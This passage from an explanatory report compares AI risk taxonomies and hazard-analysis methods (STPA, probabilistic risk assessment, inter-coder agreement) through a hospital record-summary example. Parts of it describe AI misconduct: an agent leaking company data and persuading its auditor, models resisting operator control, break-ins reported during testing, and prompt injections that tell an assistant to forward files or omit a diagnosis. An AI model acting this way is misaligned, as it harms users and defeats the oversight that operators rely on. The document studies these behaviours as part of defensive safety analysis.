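| Others copy it into letters and records | 3.1 False or misleading information | Information integrity |
| The patient receives the wrong treatment | No category of its own; 3.1 and 5.1 mention such harm | No category of its own; the text on confabulation mentions it |

An analyst who reads only subdomain 3.1 of the MIT repository will find entries on the false statement, but probably few on why a busy doctor would believe it. Entries on that are more likely to be in subdomain 5.1, whose definition mentions harm from inappropriate use of AI in a medical emergency. The two subdomains do not refer to each other.

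NIST does connect its categories in the text. Besides linking automation bias to confabulation, it notes under information integrity that generative AI can make misinformation easier to spread, particularly when the content stems from confabulations. But it makes these connections only in passing and leaves them out of the short list of definitions. Footnote 5 separates the steps further by putting confabulation in its technical group and the other two categories under misuse.

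In the 2026 version of their paper, Slattery and colleagues write that many risks come from interactions between human decisions and the behaviour of AI systems, and that the lists they reviewed rarely explained these interactions. They describe the entity value "other" as covering both such interactions and unclear cases. The causal codes for false information fit their remark about the lists, since nearly all give AI as the entity, even though the harm in the definition occurs when a person acts on a false belief.

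## Official lists that sort risks by their source

Some official lists organise their entries by the source of the risk, which neither the MIT repository nor the NIST profile reliably records. China's main AI standards committee separates risks of the technology from risks of its use. The European Union's code of practice for developers of advanced AI keeps sources and risks in separate lists, which works better because one risk can then have several sources. No official list separates the model from its deployment exactly where a safety analyst would.

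### Inherent, application and derivative risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) sorts risks into two main groups, inherent risks of AI and risks in its application. TC260 is China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, and Sheehan and Singer (2025) call it the country's most influential AI standards body in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*.

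Version 2.0, which TC260 released in September 2025, adds derivative risks, meaning the effects of large-scale use of AI on society and the environment. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists examples in its summary *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, including job losses, pressure on energy supplies, amplified bias and threats to education.

TC260's "inherent" category is broader than "model-intrinsic", because "inherent" here means something like "part of the technology", and much of the technology belongs to the deployment. The group includes model hazards such as false output and poor robustness, but also risks from data and from AI systems as a whole, which in the 2024 version extend to computing infrastructure and the supply chain. The data risks include privacy leakage, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global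 Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). For example, if a company leaves its customers' chats on an unprotected server, private data can leak without any fault in the model.

The risk that AI helps people with weapons has the opposite problem. It comes largely from the model, but TC260 puts it under application. According to China Daily (2025), the reasoning in version 2.0 is that training data may include basic knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, some systems also have tools for retrieving documents, and extremists or terrorists could exploit the result. This explanation covers the model, the deployment and the user, yet the entry can go in only one group. The MIT team's abandoned draft, which separated internal from external causes, had a value for "both".

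TC260 sometimes lists what is arguably one problem in two groups. Version 2.0 classifies a biased model as an inherent risk and the amplification of bias in society as a derivative risk. Both entries make sense because the first is a cause and the second is a harm, but an analyst who copies them into a hazard log could count the problem twice.

More surprisingly, the framework's 2024 categories, reproduced in DLA Piper's *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), include AI that becomes uncontrollable as an ethical risk of application. A model that learned in training to resist its operators would therefore be in the same main group as an ordinary model that somebody uses for propaganda.

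The law firm DLA Piper also noted that the 2024 version sorted risks without grading them. Version 2.0 grades them on five levels, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC, the level depends on the setting, the scale of use and how intelligent the system is. Setting and scale depend on the deployment, so the same flaw could be rated low in a homework helper and high in a power station while staying in the same category. The grading is an improvement because it keeps a risk's severity separate from its source.

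Version 2.0 seems less convenient for deciding who should act. The 2024 version had separate advice for each group of people involved with AI, but TC260 has since reorganised the advice by stage of the AI lifecycle. A hospital that only uses AI will probably have to search several stages for the advice that applies to it.

### Misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition, came out in February 2026. Written with guidance from more than 100 experts, it reviews the evidence and groups risks into three categories.

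| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fraud, deepfakes and other criminal content; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable output and actions; loss of control over AI |
| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions |

These lists group risks by whether somebody meant harm, whether the AI system failed, and whether the harm comes from widespread use. These criteria don't show where the hazard is. For example, a model's ability to find security flaws is in its weights no matter who uses the model, but the lists classify that ability as a "malicious use" risk because of what criminals do with it.

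A malfunction can come from either the model or the deployment. In one of the report's examples, an AI agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. The model may have made a poor decision, or the deployment may have given the agent access to a tool it should not have had.

Bengio and colleagues state that the categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive", and several overlap in the report. The section on unintended failures has a box on deliberate attacks, which covers prompt injection and refers to the section on cyberattacks for more about AI systems as targets. The section on manipulation is under malicious use but also covers emotional dependence that nobody intended. Loss of control is under malfunctions, though a person could cause it by instructing an AI system to undermine human control.

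Over-reliance fits awkwardly in the systemic group. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. A product's designer can change how much effort a correction takes, and the hazard would exist even if only one hospital used the product. It becomes systemic only when many people rely on AI in this way.

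The 2026 edition also covers fewer subjects than the previous one. Bengio and colleagues limited it to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. An analyst will therefore find no category in it for memorised personal data, even though the hazard still exists. NIST's footnote 5, by contrast, includes privacy in all three of its groups.

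The section on loss of control is more useful for tracing risks to their sources than the three main groups. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: the AI system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do harm. Capabilities and tendencies come mostly from the model, and access comes from the deployment. Because all three are necessary, the section describes an interaction hazard, although the name of the group it belongs to suggests that something in the AI system has broken.

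### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies a similar division to many more risks. The divisions may be similar because Yoshua Bengio led the International AI Safety Report and chaired one of the Code's working groups.

The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. The safety chapter applies only to the few developers whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Bengio and colleagues use the same phrase for risks that result from widespread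 use, so a risk that is systemic in one document may not be in the other.

An appendix to the chapter has three lists of sources and a separate list of four risks that every signatory must assess.

| List | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model capabilities | 14 | Carrying out cyberattacks; helping with weapons; using tools; evading human oversight |
| Model propensities | 10 | Hallucinating; discriminatory bias; resisting changes to its goals |
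| Affordances and other sources | 13 | Access to tools; level of human oversight; number of users; weak infrastructure security |
| Specified systemic risks | 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |

A capability is something a model can do, a propensity is something it tends to do, and an affordance is something its surroundings allow it to do. For example, the ability to manipulate people is a capability, the tendency to do so is a propensity, and the distortion of many people's beliefs is a systemic risk. The distinction is useful because a model could be very persuasive but have no tendency to mislead people. A developer who measured only its persuasiveness would not know whether the danger came from the model's own behaviour or from what users might ask of it.

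Tools appear in two of the lists, as a capability (the model's ability to use them) and as an affordance (its access to them). A model that can operate a web browser cannot do much harm with that skill in a product that has no browser.

A signatory first compiles possible risks under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then considers the nature and sources of each risk, decides which are systemic, adds any of the four specified risks that are missing, and writes scenarios in which each risk might occur. CSET points out that this process obliges developers to look beyond capabilities. Under its 2025 safety policy, by contrast, OpenAI selects its priorities by capability.

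The Code defines a source as a factor that could give rise to systemic risk "alone or in combination with other factors", which allows for interactions. The AI Act has a simpler version of this idea. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110*, which explains part of the Act, systemic risk increases with both a model's capabilities and its reach. Reach is a property of the deployment, since it grows as more people and products use the same weights.

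### Where the Code puts the line

The Code's lists of capabilities and propensities come close to a list of model-intrinsic hazards, but its third list mixes model-intrinsic and deployment factors. It includes the number of users and the motivation of potential attackers, which do not depend on the model's weights. It also includes a model's lack of explainability and the ease of removing its guardrails. Labelling the whole list "deployment" would misclassify these two, because they depend heavily on how the developer built and trained the model.

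The word "model" is also broader in the Code than in safety analysis. The Code's glossary treats copies with different tools or safeguards as versions of the same model. If a company gives its assistant access to email, which exposes it to prompt injection, a safety analyst would say that only the deployment has changed. Under the Code, the assistant with email access is another version of the model, so the resulting risk can "stem from the model". That definition makes sense for a law about developers, who often release a model with tools attached, but an analyst can't copy the phrase into a hazard log.

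The AI company Hugging Face raised a related concern in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft of the Code, which warned against "an entirely model-level context-agnostic approach". The final version partly addresses this. Its safety chapter still concerns models rather than systems, but developers must consider the software that others may build a model into, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. They must also test the model with tools and scaffolding equivalent to those they expect people to use. Such tests can reveal some interaction hazards before release, although no developer can foresee every product.

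Separating the sources also helps a developer decide whether an earlier finding still applies. Under the Code, a new model can count as "similarly safe" to an older one for a given risk if the developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to occur, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and there is no known difference in capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. The developer then need not bring in outside evaluators for that risk. This resembles the substitution test, but with a list of what has to stay the same.

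### Risk sources in ISO/IEC 23894

The 2023 international standard ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks and has an annex on risk sources. ISO sells the full text, but the annex headings are public: complexity of the environment, lack of transparency and explainability, level of automation, machine learning, system hardware, the system life cycle, and technology readiness.

In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) explain that the standard relies on ISO's general risk management vocabulary. That vocabulary defines a risk source as an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination, which is almost the same as the EU Code's definition. Golpayegani and colleagues treat hazards and threats as two types of risk source.

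The ISO headings name sources without mixing in harms, so they avoid a main weakness of the MIT and NIST lists. But they don't separate the model from its deployment. The machine learning heading mostly concerns the model and its data, while the level of automation is a decision about the product. A lack of transparency could come from an inscrutable network or a secretive supplier. The headings are also very broad, so they work better as reminders of where to look than as entries in a log.

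*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) is a more detailed catalogue for general-purpose AI. It notes that some risk sources could belong to several categories, offers its categories only as a search aid, and leaves readers to choose their own taxonomy. This is sensible for a catalogue, but it means each analyst has to repeat the hard decisions about how to classify risk sources.

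### The five test cases

The table shows where each test case fits in the four lists. Where a list does not name the hazard, the table gives the nearest entry, marked with a question mark.

| Hazard | TC260 | International AI Safety Report | EU Code's sources | ISO/IEC 23894 | Source by the earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Inherent | Malfunction | Propensity | Machine learning (?) | Model |
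| Leakage of memorised personal data | Inherent | Outside the 2026 edition's scope | None named | Machine learning (?) | Model |
| Prompt injection | Inherent (?) | Malfunction, with a pointer to cyberattacks | Access to tools, plus ease of removing guardrails (?) | Machine learning and complexity of the environment (?) | Interaction |
| Over-reliance by users | Derivative (?) | Systemic | Level of human oversight, plus inappropriate use (?) | Level of automation (?) | Deployment |
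| Help with weapons | Application | Malicious use | Capability, plus number and motivation of malicious actors | None | Model |

The EU Code does best on help with weapons. TC260, NIST and Bengio and colleagues all classify such help by what the user does. The Code treats the ability to help as a property of the model, the people who might exploit it as a separate source of risk, and the attack as a risk in another list. This separation lets a developer see that banning a terrorist's account does not remove the model's capability.

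The Code is weaker on leaked personal data. It lists privacy as an example of a risk, but its 37 sources of risk do not include memorisation. The lists are explicitly not exhaustive, so a developer could add it, but a developer who only followed the lists would find no obvious cause for the privacy risk.

Prompt injection still falls into two groups in most of the lists. In TC260's framework it best fits adversarial attacks, which are among the inherent risks, but the attack depends just as much on the product's access to strangers' text. The Code's nearest description of the model's weakness is the ease of removing its guardrails, which is closer to jailbreaking. With prompt injection, an attacker might hide instructions in an email telling an assistant to forward a file. This is an ordinary request that no guardrail forbids, and it is a problem because the wrong person made it.

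An entry that fits two groups is a problem only when it must be placed in just one. Under the Code, a developer can record tool access and the model's weakness as two sources of one risk, which is the correct way to describe an interaction hazard.

### What separate lists solve

Listing sources separately from harms removes some of the double counting found in the other lists. NIST has one category for leaked personal data and another for copied text, although memorisation can cause both. In a separate list of sources, memorisation needs only one entry, which the analyst can connect to both harms. The analyst can also connect several sources to one harm without counting that harm more than once.

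The Code mostly leaves developers to work out which sources contribute to which risks, though its description of loss of control names a few likely sources, such as deception and self-replication. The 37 sources and 4 specified risks alone make 148 possible pairs, many of them probably irrelevant to any one product. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a literature review with 13 categories of risk, also treats sources separately from risks. It records what other researchers have written without assessing whether any of the risks or sources is plausible.

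The Code's high threshold also limits its use in ordinary safety work. One hospital's false summaries can injure patients without having a significant impact on the EU market. The hospital can still use the Code's list of risk sources, but it needs its own list of harms.

Golpayegani and colleagues separate the steps further, with a vocabulary of 44 risk sources, 4 consequences, 5 impacts and 20 controls. A consequence is the direct outcome of a risk, and an impact is the effect on people, society or the environment. In the hospital, the model's tendency to invent things would be a risk source, a wrong prescription a consequence, and the patient's injury an impact. A control can apply at any step, so the pharmacist's allergy check counts as one even though it doesn't change the model.

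The vocabulary also lets users attach a risk to a whole AI system or to one of its components. For example, an analyst could list confabulation under the model and overly broad access under the records interface. Golpayegani and colleagues designed the vocabulary for documents that computers can search. A small hospital would probably not need all of it and could record much the same information in a few extra spreadsheet columns.

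### Disputes over blame

Sorting risks by source can start arguments about who is to blame. If a hazard log has only one box for the source, writing "model" makes the developer appear responsible, while writing "deployment" makes the hospital appear responsible. Each has a reason to dispute the label, and the hazard may stay unfixed while they do. Bengio and colleagues note that liability for harm by AI agents is already difficult to attribute, particularly when several agents interact and it is hard to tell when or how the failure happened.

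A single label can also hide the interaction that caused the harm. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from a China-based organisation with Chinese and foreign contributors, stresses that risks arise across tool use, organisational processes and social networks as well as from a model's output. It groups risks mainly by their effects, under headings such as "Critical System Risks" and "Information Integrity Risks". This avoids arguments about the source, but a heading such as "Critical System Risks" does not identify what to repair after a power station fails.

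The World Internet Conference's approach also depends on identifying the source of a risk, because it wants each organisation's responsibility to reflect its actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications. After an accident, investigators can apply that rule only if they know which of these contributed.

Separate fields are better, with one each for what the model contributed, what the deployment contributed, what harm resulted and who can act. An interaction hazard then has an entry in both of the first two fields, and neither entry determines who should pay. The EU Code already requires something similar for serious incidents. Developers must report the chain of events, the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The Code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little more willing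 to record their own part.

Separate fields don't guarantee honest or well-informed answers. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed its models' break-ins mainly to the test environment, which would have been enough to complete a form with one box for the source. A form with two boxes would also have required an entry for the model. Anthropic might still have written "none", but that would have been a specific claim about the models, and others could have asked for evidence.

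## From list entries to a hazard analysis

The lists describe hazards of AI in general, so an analyst still has to work out which ones apply to a particular product and how each could lead to harm. Two methods from older industries help. In probabilistic risk assessment, the analyst breaks a possible accident into steps and estimates how likely each step is. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and uses it to look for possible accidents.

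### Probabilistic risk assessment

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers have used for decades, to general-purpose AI. Their hazard taxonomy has four headings: capabilities (such as planning), domain knowledge (such as computer security), affordances (such as internet access) and impact domains (the areas of life where the harm occurs). Each heading divides into groups, then single features, then clusters of hazards and finally individual hazards.

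Assessors take the features one at a time, imagine each at the highest level plausible for this system while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. For example, a hospital's summary tool with read-only access to patients' records can mislead a doctor. If it could also write to them, it could change a record without any doctor noticing. Assessors then consider features in pairs, because two that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

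The MIT repository has a supporting role. Wisakanto and colleagues leave the lowest levels of the taxonomy partly unfilled and name four places to look for more hazards: established catalogues from other fields, such as MITRE ATT&CK for hacking techniques; catalogues of AI hazards in one field, such as finance; repositories of AI risks and incidents; and new ideas from the assessors and outside experts. They describe repositories like MIT's as "libraries of previously recognized prototypes". A supporting role seems right, because if the repository has nothing on some capability, the taxonomy still has a heading for it and the assessor still has to think about it. An assessor who worked only from the repository would probably not notice the gap.

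Once assessors have identified a hazard, they trace the steps from it to a harm and estimate each one. In the simplest case, they multiply the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it does, and the probability that harm follows from the misuse. If these were 50%, 10% and 1%, the result would be one in 2,000. Each estimate has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. A person determined enough to misuse a tool is more likely than the average user to get past its safeguards, so an estimate based on average users would be too low.

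Assessors then assign the result to one of nine likelihood bands, the lowest for events less likely than one in a trillion, and one of six severity levels. The bands are broad because nobody can give exact probabilities for events that have never happened. When several scenarios concern the same group of features, the final report shows the highest risk rather than the average, so that mild scenarios don't hide a severe one. The spreadsheet that guides assessors through the process was still an early version in initial user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it.

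### How STPA works

STPA doesn't require probabilities. It has four steps, which are easiest to follow with something simple, such as a railway level crossing.

1. The analyst names the losses that people want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is that someone dies, and the hazard is that a car is on the tracks when a train arrives.
2. The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The crossing operator lowers and raises the barrier, and a sensor tells the operator that a train is coming.
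3. For each command, the analyst asks four questions. Could it be dangerous not to give it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long? The operator could fail to lower the barrier, lower it while a car is on the tracks, lower it too late, or raise it again too early. These are unsafe control actions.
4. The analyst works out why each unsafe control action might happen. The operator might raise the barrier too early because one train has passed and nothing shows that a second is coming. These explanations are causal scenarios, which the STPA handbook calls loss scenarios.

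In the last scenario, the sensor, the barrier and the operator all work as intended, so a method limited to finding parts that might break would miss it.

### A trial on frontier AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent that runs experiments inside the company that developed it. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, so other AI models and a human auditor check the agent's work. The paper lists six losses and examines one, the loss of the company's intellectual property. The corresponding hazard is that the agent sends confidential data outside the company.

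Mylius found a variety of causes. In one scenario, the company detects a leak but delays shutting the agent down because managers want to finish urgent research and the security staff have no authority to overrule them. In another, a bug leaves the agent with information that a memory reset should have erased, and nothing checks whether the reset worked. In a third, the agent persuades the auditor to approve suspicious work, which can happen only if the auditor is open to persuasion and the design lets the agent's arguments reach the auditor.

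Mylius compared the STPA results with a published sketch of a safety case for the same scenario to see what a less structured analysis had missed. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. STPA identified several causes that the safety case would need to address. But the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and nobody ran an unstructured analysis with the same time and staff. Mylius concludes only that unstructured methods may miss such causes, and accepts that other systematic methods might also find them.

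The study has other limits. It covers only the period after deployment and works through four unsafe control actions as illustrations. It relies on a published description rather than a real company's system. It also takes its 18 hazards as given, so it mostly tested how well STPA finds causes rather than hazards. The chosen hazard names the agent, although the STPA handbook advises against naming components. The analysis therefore excludes an employee who causes the same loss by emailing the same code to a competitor.

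A common objection to hazard analysis is that it takes too much work. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Fixing those defects would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a similar coding agent, using only public documents. Using STPA, they found that an order to stop the agent could come too late to matter. Using one of the other methods, which examines how ordinary work varies from day to day, they found that when a company upgrades its model overnight, the monitors are still calibrated to the old one, a problem that involves no failure. They warn that different analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards.

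### Criticism of how AI developers look for hazards

The major AI companies' safety policies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but as of 2025 Mylius found no description in them of a systematic method for finding hazards. Feakins and colleagues make the broader criticism that safety cases for advanced AI mostly rely on testing a finished model for dangerous capabilities and treating it as safe to release if testers don't find any. Engineers make aircraft engines safe through decisions throughout development, and nobody would accept an engine simply because it had survived tests such as having birds fired into it.

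Feakins and colleagues also find the definitions of hazards inconsistent. Some safety cases consider only catastrophes that would cost billions of dollars or thousands of lives. They ask whether a model having learned the wrong goal becomes a hazardous event only when the damage passes that threshold. In Guide 51's terms, the size of the harm affects the risk but not whether something is a hazard. Analysts can reasonably use a threshold to decide which hazards to work on first, but they should still log the hazards that fall below it.

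Their example begins with two hazards that developers already watch for, deceptive models and help with weapons, so it shows how to argue about a hazard better than it shows how to find one.

### Recoding three entries

Entries from the MIT and NIST lists need more detail before they can be used in either method. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that identifying a risk means identifying its sources, possible events, existing controls and consequences. A typical list entry includes one or two of these. Rao and colleagues argue that a risk description should at least specify the situation in which harm might occur, because a vague entry can cover many different harms.

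An analyst can add the missing information in six steps:

1. Read the entry in its original document, since a single person usually did the repository's coding.
2. Rewrite it as one sentence about this product. If that takes two sentences, split the entry.
3. Record its level: cause, hazard or harm.
4. Record its locus (model, deployment or interaction), using the substitution test or, if that is inconclusive, the hazard's origin.
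5. Record the evidence, with the version of the model and the date.
6. Record who can act, and whether they can remove the source or only reduce the harm.

The table does this for a hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' records. The hospital and its evidence are invented.

| Field | Confabulation (NIST) | Over-reliance and unsafe use (MIT) | Data privacy (NIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten entry | The tool writes false statements into summaries | Doctors approve summaries without opening the record | One patient's details appear in another patient's summary |
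| Level | Hazard | Cause | Harm |
| Locus | Model | Deployment | Interaction |
| Evidence | 4 serious errors in 200 summaries of the current version | Experiments elsewhere, nothing from this hospital | One case during the trial period |
| Who can act | The developer can reduce the tendency; the hospital can require a quotation for each statement | The hospital | The hospital can restrict access; the developer can train the model to keep patients apart |

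The rewritten entries leave out risks that don't apply to this tool, such as people becoming attached to chatbots. Memorised personal data also falls under NIST's privacy category, but it has a different locus, so it needs its own row.

The locus of the privacy entry is an interaction because changing either the tool's file access or the model could prevent the harm. If the tool could open only one patient's file at a time, it would have no other patient's file to confuse it with. A model that never confused two patients would also prevent the harm, even with access to every file.

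*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) recommends linking each risk to the people who can identify it and the stage at which they can do so. Those people may not be able to fix it. For example, a pharmacist may be the first to notice a wrong allergy but can't change the tool, so the log should also show whom the pharmacist has to tell.

### A small STPA of the summary tool

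The level of each entry largely determines where it enters the STPA. The privacy entry is a harm, so it belongs with the losses. A team worried about wrong prescriptions might have listed only injuries, and the entry adds a second loss:

- A patient is injured. The hazard is that staff treat a patient on the basis of false or missing information.
- A patient's private details reach someone with no right to see them. The hazard is that staff can see details of patients they aren't treating.

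Neither hazard mentions AI, because STPA describes hazards as states of the whole system. Confabulation and over-reliance are therefore causes here, although confabulation was coded as a hazard in the recoding.

The control structure has four controllers:

| Controller | Control action | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Replaces the model inside the tool | Test scores and complaints from hospitals |
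| Hospital's safety office | Suspends the tool | Error reports from doctors |
| Summary tool | Drafts a summary | The patient's record |
| Doctor | Approves the summary, which then joins the record | The draft, and the full record if the doctor opens it |

The next table puts the four questions to two of the control actions.

| | Doctor approves a summary | Safety office suspends the tool |
|---|---|---|
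| Not done | A correct allergy warning never reaches the record | The tool stays in use although serious errors have become common |
| Done when it is dangerous | A false statement enters the record | Night staff suddenly have no summaries and miss something important |
| Wrong time | The doctor approves before the latest test results arrive | Errors have already spread into letters to other hospitals |
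| Wrong duration | Does not apply | The tool returns before anyone has tested the repair |

The most obvious danger is that a doctor approves a false statement. The list entries cover two causes of this, the model's confabulation and the doctor's over-reliance on the model. Without the lists, an analyst might have recorded only "human error" as the cause.

The diagram shows three scenarios that none of the three entries describes. In the first, doctors do notice errors and correct them on the screen, but the tool doesn't record the corrections. The safety office receives no reports and concludes that the tool is accurate, so more careful checking by doctors hides more of the tool's errors from the people who could suspend it.

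In the second, the supplier replaces the model without telling the hospital. The four errors in 200 summaries came from the old version, so the hospital no longer has an error rate for the tool it is using. This is similar to the overnight upgrade that Carlucci and colleagues describe.

The third comes from a loop in the diagram. An approved summary joins the record, and the tool reads the record when it drafts the next summary. If a doctor approves a summary containing a false allergy in March, the allergy can reappear in June as an established fact. Anyone who checks the June summary against the record will find that they match. The loop gradually weakens the hospital's best defence against false summaries, which is to compare them with the record. A simple remedy is to mark approved summaries as AI-written and stop the tool from using them as sources.

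An imaginative reader might have derived the third scenario from the MIT subdomain on pollution of the information ecosystem, or the second from NIST's category on components from suppliers, but only by knowing facts about this hospital that no general list contains. For the third scenario, the reader would need to know that approved summaries return to the tool, and for the second, that the supplier can replace the model without notice.

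A language model could draft many of these scenarios, as one did for Carlucci and colleagues, who reviewed its output. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such AI-assisted analysis tools and finds hazards in them. For instance, someone could steer an analysis by tampering with the system description, or different versions of a model could produce parts of the same analysis without anyone noticing.

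### Checking the recoding with Cohen's kappa

Recoding involves judgement, so a second person should repeat some of it independently. Suppose two coders sort the same 100 entries by locus, using only "model" and "deployment" for simplicity. Each labels 60 entries "model" and 40 "deployment", and they agree on 80.

| | Second coder: model | Second coder: deployment |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: model | 50 | 10 |
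| First coder: deployment | 10 | 30 |

Some of the 80% agreement could be due to chance, because two people who assigned labels at random would also agree on many entries. If each picked "model" 60% of the time and "deployment" 40% of the time, both would pick "model" for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of entries and "deployment" for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. They would therefore agree on 52% of entries by chance.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the coders covered:

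kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

The coders agreed 28 percentage points more often than chance would predict, out of a possible 48, a ratio of about 0.58. This counts as "moderate" agreement, one band below "substantial", on the Landis and Koch scale, which *SoK* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to cyberattacks, uses for its own coding.

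Even this figure is uncertain. With 100 entries, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.75, and smaller samples give much wider intervals. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared experts' ranking of security risks with a ranking based on incidents, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near-misses. Kappa was 0.20, but with only 17 risks to compare, the 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings might agree fairly well or no better than chance.

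Kappa can also be low when coders rarely disagree. If each coder called 95 of the 100 entries "model" and they agreed on 92, chance agreement would be about 90% and kappa only 0.16. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, had this problem. One AI judge's labels had a kappa of 0.85 with human labels for one kind of violation, but slightly below zero for two rare kinds. Coders should therefore report the full table as well as kappa.

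The 20 disagreements are the most useful part of the exercise. In this example they split ten each way, so neither coder leans towards one label. Many of the disputed entries are probably interaction hazards that fit neither of the two labels, and adding the third label might resolve them. If all 20 had gone the same way, the coders would more likely have understood "model" differently, perhaps because one counted the product's built-in instructions as part of the model.

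Written rules help people label entries consistently. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), two engineers labelled about a fifth of 156 service failures by root cause, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules. A later check of agreement on 31 failures gave a kappa of 0.89. The four categories, which included infrastructure failures and operational failures, were probably easier to tell apart than model and deployment hazards.

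If agreement on a field stays low, the analysis should mark that field as doubtful. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, does this for its codes on how the systems failed. Agreement on those codes fell below 0.80, a conventional threshold for a measure similar to kappa, so the study treats every finding that depends on them as provisional. By that standard, a hospital with a kappa of 0.58 shouldn't yet use the locus field alone to decide who has to fix what.

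### Can an analysis be complete?

However well analysts recode a list, it can't show that they have found every hazard:

1. An analysis is complete only if it includes every hazard of the system.
2. A list contains the hazards that its compilers knew about when they wrote it.
3. A system can have hazards that nobody knew about then, or that depend on how this particular system fits together.
4. Therefore an analyst who has dealt with every entry has covered the list, and may still have missed hazards of the system.

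The hospital's loop from summary to record and back is an example of the third premise. Making the categories exhaustive doesn't defeat the conclusion. Every hazard has a source in the model, the deployment or both, so those three labels cover every hazard, but somebody has to think of a hazard before labelling it. An empty category might mean that there is no such hazard or that nobody looked.

Structural methods have much the same problem. STPA's four questions cover nearly every way a command can be unsafe, but only for commands in the diagram. Wisakanto and colleagues state that it is impossible to list all the ways AI could cause harm, and Carlucci and colleagues offer their scenarios as candidates, not as a complete set. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) advises assessors to go through every category of hazard source and consider how the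 categories interact, but not to rely on hazard analysis alone.

Analysts can estimate how many hazards they have missed by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and the other finds 20, with 15 in common. The first team found three quarters of the second team's hazards. If it also found three quarters of all hazards, the total is about 40. Together the teams found 35, so they missed about five. The estimate assumes that the teams are independent and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Two teams that both start from the MIT repository will tend to find and overlook the same hazards, which makes the estimate too low.

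A list can also narrow the search for hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may anchor on predefined categories and give less thought to unusual risks. A long list can make this worse, because an analyst who has worked through 24 subdomains will feel thorough and may have little energy left for the diagram.

But an analyst who ignored the lists would miss things too. In the hospital's diagram, the patient's record is information that the tool receives. Some of it comes from outside, such as letters from other clinics, and somebody could write a letter with a hidden instruction to leave out a diagnosis. If the model obeyed, the letter's author would in effect be a fifth controller. The diagram doesn't include this controller, so the analyst wouldn't ask the four questions about it. Both the MIT repository and the NIST profile cover attacks on AI systems, and either could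 have prompted the analyst to add it.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) supports this reply. It compared standard STPA with DeepSTPA, an extended version that also covers how developers build a machine-learning system and what its parts do. The standard version found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, though DeepSTPA took longer and was more complex. The paper also proposed DeepSTPA, so the comparison isn't neutral, but the result is plausible because a more detailed diagram contains more commands to examine.

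In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), people using STPA on safety-critical software scored 12% higher for effectiveness than people who listed how each component could fail, and 21% higher than people who used fault trees. They took 22 minutes longer on average than the people who listed component failures. The experiment compared STPA only with these two older methods, so it doesn't show whether STPA works better than a checklist of AI hazards.

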